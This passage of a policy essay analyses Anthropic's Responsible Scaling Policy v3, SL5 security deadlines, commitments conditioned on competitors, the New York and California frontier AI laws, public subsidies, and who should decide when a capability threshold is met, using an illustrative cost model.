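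GovAI's researchers object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it commit to minimum staffing or spending for each goal, which would add little burden and give outsiders something to check. Meeting every goal also wouldn't guarantee a particular security level, so Anthropic could still fall short of SL4.

The deadlines also lagged behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic had written that AI might automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then, but its largest security goal was due several months later. When it declared the research threshold met on 10 November, the central records were not due for another seven weeks.

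### Building the slow parts first

A rule could instead require a developer to finish the slow parts by fixed dates but let it leave the safeguard off until the trigger is met. The developer would not pay to operate the safeguard until it needed the protection. The SL5 Task Force aims for activation to take six months. If the $24 billion loss builds up evenly over 36 months, cutting the wait to six months would reduce the loss to $4 billion.

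A rule that requires specific preparations is fairly easy to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a company has given its chip supplier a specification or finished the shielding in a building, but nobody can easily confirm that the company could keep out a state attacker.

Anthropic's February list of candidate projects included a study of confidential computing throughout model development and a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs. Both concern parts of SL5 that take a long time. Anthropic chose the isolated environment and the output checks instead. It may be pursuing the others privately, but it has given no public dates for them.

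The developer may still refuse to turn on the finished safeguard if changing the rule is easier than working under it. The safeguard's parts may also fail to work together. A rule could reduce both problems by requiring the developer to run some of its research in the secure facility for a few weeks each year. Anthropic already promised such rehearsals in its 2024 policy for several emergencies, including a pause in training.

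### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer loses less by stopping if its competitors are far behind or equally careful. In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only in those situations. In the table, "advanced model" means one past the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an advanced model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
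| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with an advanced model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

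A single careless competitor close behind releases Anthropic from both of its promises to delay, because the company then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. This is also the situation people worry about most. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of being visibly careful, the chance that all four were visibly careful would be only 24%.

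The evidence is also hard to get. A company can't see its competitors' unreleased models, and ailabwatch doubts that a developer could prove its security level even if it wanted to. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgment. Since clear evidence could oblige Anthropic to delay, the company has a financial reason not to look very hard. And if two developers made the same promise, each could wait for the other to prove itself first.

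Anthropic also judges whether its own argument about risk is strong enough. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves the company with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Since April 2026, Anthropic has said in its policy that it may pause in other situations too, which it was already free to do. In the July version, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in those situations.

### What the laws require

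A law that stopped every developer would change their incentives most, because no developer would fall behind a domestic competitor by obeying it and no company could rewrite it on its own. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act includes such a stop in its requirements for safety frameworks.

Both laws make a large developer publish a framework and follow it. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), requires the framework to describe how the developer defines dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. A developer that commits to stopping when a safeguard is missing has to stop, but one that commits only to considering a stop just has to consider it. The laws therefore make firm commitments enforceable, which gives developers a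 reason to avoid making them.

New York originally went further. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the act barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The 2026 amendment replaced that ban with framework requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's limit, and $3 million for any later one. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

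Changing a framework has even lighter consequences for a developer than violating it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives developers 30 days after a "material modification" to publish and justify it, and New York sets the same deadline. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California doesn't define that term. A developer could find on 1 June that its model had reached a threshold, remove the requirement on 2 June and wait until the start of July to publish and justify the change.

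A promise to pause might not be in the document that the state enforces. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it could drop a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its legal obligations.

The laws do make it harder for a developer to hide that it skipped a safeguard. New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must also send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But a developer could still amend the safeguard requirement in its framework.

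The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills in the details of its AI Act. Anthropic says the code, like the two state laws, requires developers to create and publish a framework, and GovAI says it also calls for safety and security reports. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman call the EU's approach much more stringent than New York's. These descriptions don't establish whether a developer under the code must stop when a safeguard is missing.

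Legislators could make policy changes more expensive by requiring advance notice instead of an explanation afterwards. At present Anthropic's board can approve a new policy and publish it on the day it takes effect. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company has always been able to revise its commitments. If it had to give 12 months' notice and obey the old rule in the meantime, the delay would cost $8 billion in the invented example. R would then rise from $3 billion to $11 billion, just above the $10 billion at which preparing becomes the cheapest choice. But a developer could give notice long before it expected the trigger, and lobbyists could persuade legislators to postpone the rule, as the US carmakers did. A national law also can't bind a developer in another country.

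Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate, and that countries agree on similar standards. It has also promised that by 15 January 2027 it will either publish a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

### Public money for what no company can build alone

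Some parts of SL5 depend on governments, however much a company spends. For example, only a government can give access to classified information for vetting staff. Anthropic wrote in February that its 2023 policy had partly relied on this kind of help. Anthropic had thought the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and had hoped that by the time they were needed, governments would see the danger and help put them in place.

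Public funding lowers c, and a national programme such as Nevo's proposed sprint could also shorten the build time. Public funding doesn't automatically lower K, so on its own it wouldn't stop a company from changing the rule in the example where R is 3 and K is 6.

The government could require the company to repay a $2 billion grant if it changed the rule. R would then rise to 5, which is still less than K. If the government also covered $2 billion of the operating cost, K would fall to 4, below R, and the company would comply. If the government paid only for construction, it could end up funding an expensive building that researchers avoid.

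The prospect of a subsidy can also delay preparation. A company that expects one next year has a reason not to start this year, unless the subsidy also covers work already done.

### Who decides that the trigger has come?

Most of these designs try to make a rule more expensive to abandon, which has a side effect when the developer also decides whether the rule applies. Once its model is near the threshold, the developer will either comply or change the rule, whichever is cheaper. With V at 24 and K at 6, declaring that the threshold has been reached costs the developer the following amounts, in billions of dollars.

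| Cost of changing the rule | Safeguard ready | Safeguard not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Impossible to change | 6 | 30 |

A rule that is hard to change works well if the developer can build the safeguard in time. The developer prepares, and declaring that its model has reached the threshold then costs it at most $6 billion. If the developer can't build the safeguard in time, the same rule raises the reward for judging the model to be below the threshold from $3 billion to $30 billion. GovAI lists this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy.

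The obvious remedy is to have somebody else make the decision, and Anthropic has adopted a weak form of this. Outside experts must review its risk report if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers see nearly everything and publish their comments. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, has approved the choice of reviewers and can ask for a review at any time.

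But the chief executive and the safety officer still make the decision, and the reviewers can't overrule them. A review is also compulsory only if the Trust asks for one or Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so the requirement is a poor check on a company reluctant to reach that conclusion.

Reviews are slow as well. METR's review of the August risk report appeared on 5 November and covered Anthropic's models as of mid-July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the nearly four months between those dates. An outside body with the power to stop training would have to work much faster, or it would be ruling on models the developer had already replaced.

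An outside judge also needs a stable definition to apply. Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that a model hasn't crossed the threshold if AI progress continues at the same pace, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. That may be the right approach, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But if a company can redefine the threshold, it keeps much of the power that the judge was meant to have.

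An independent judge would face the same unclear evidence. METR's researchers saw the unredacted figures and still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The rule therefore has to specify what happens when the judge is unsure. Ambiguous evidence could let a developer continue for years if the judge has to show that a model is dangerous, or stop it for years if the developer has to show that the model is safe.

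Anthropic has promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them and how they would stay independent. The evaluators could see a new model during training, which would remove most of the lag. They could stop that training only if they were given the authority to do so.
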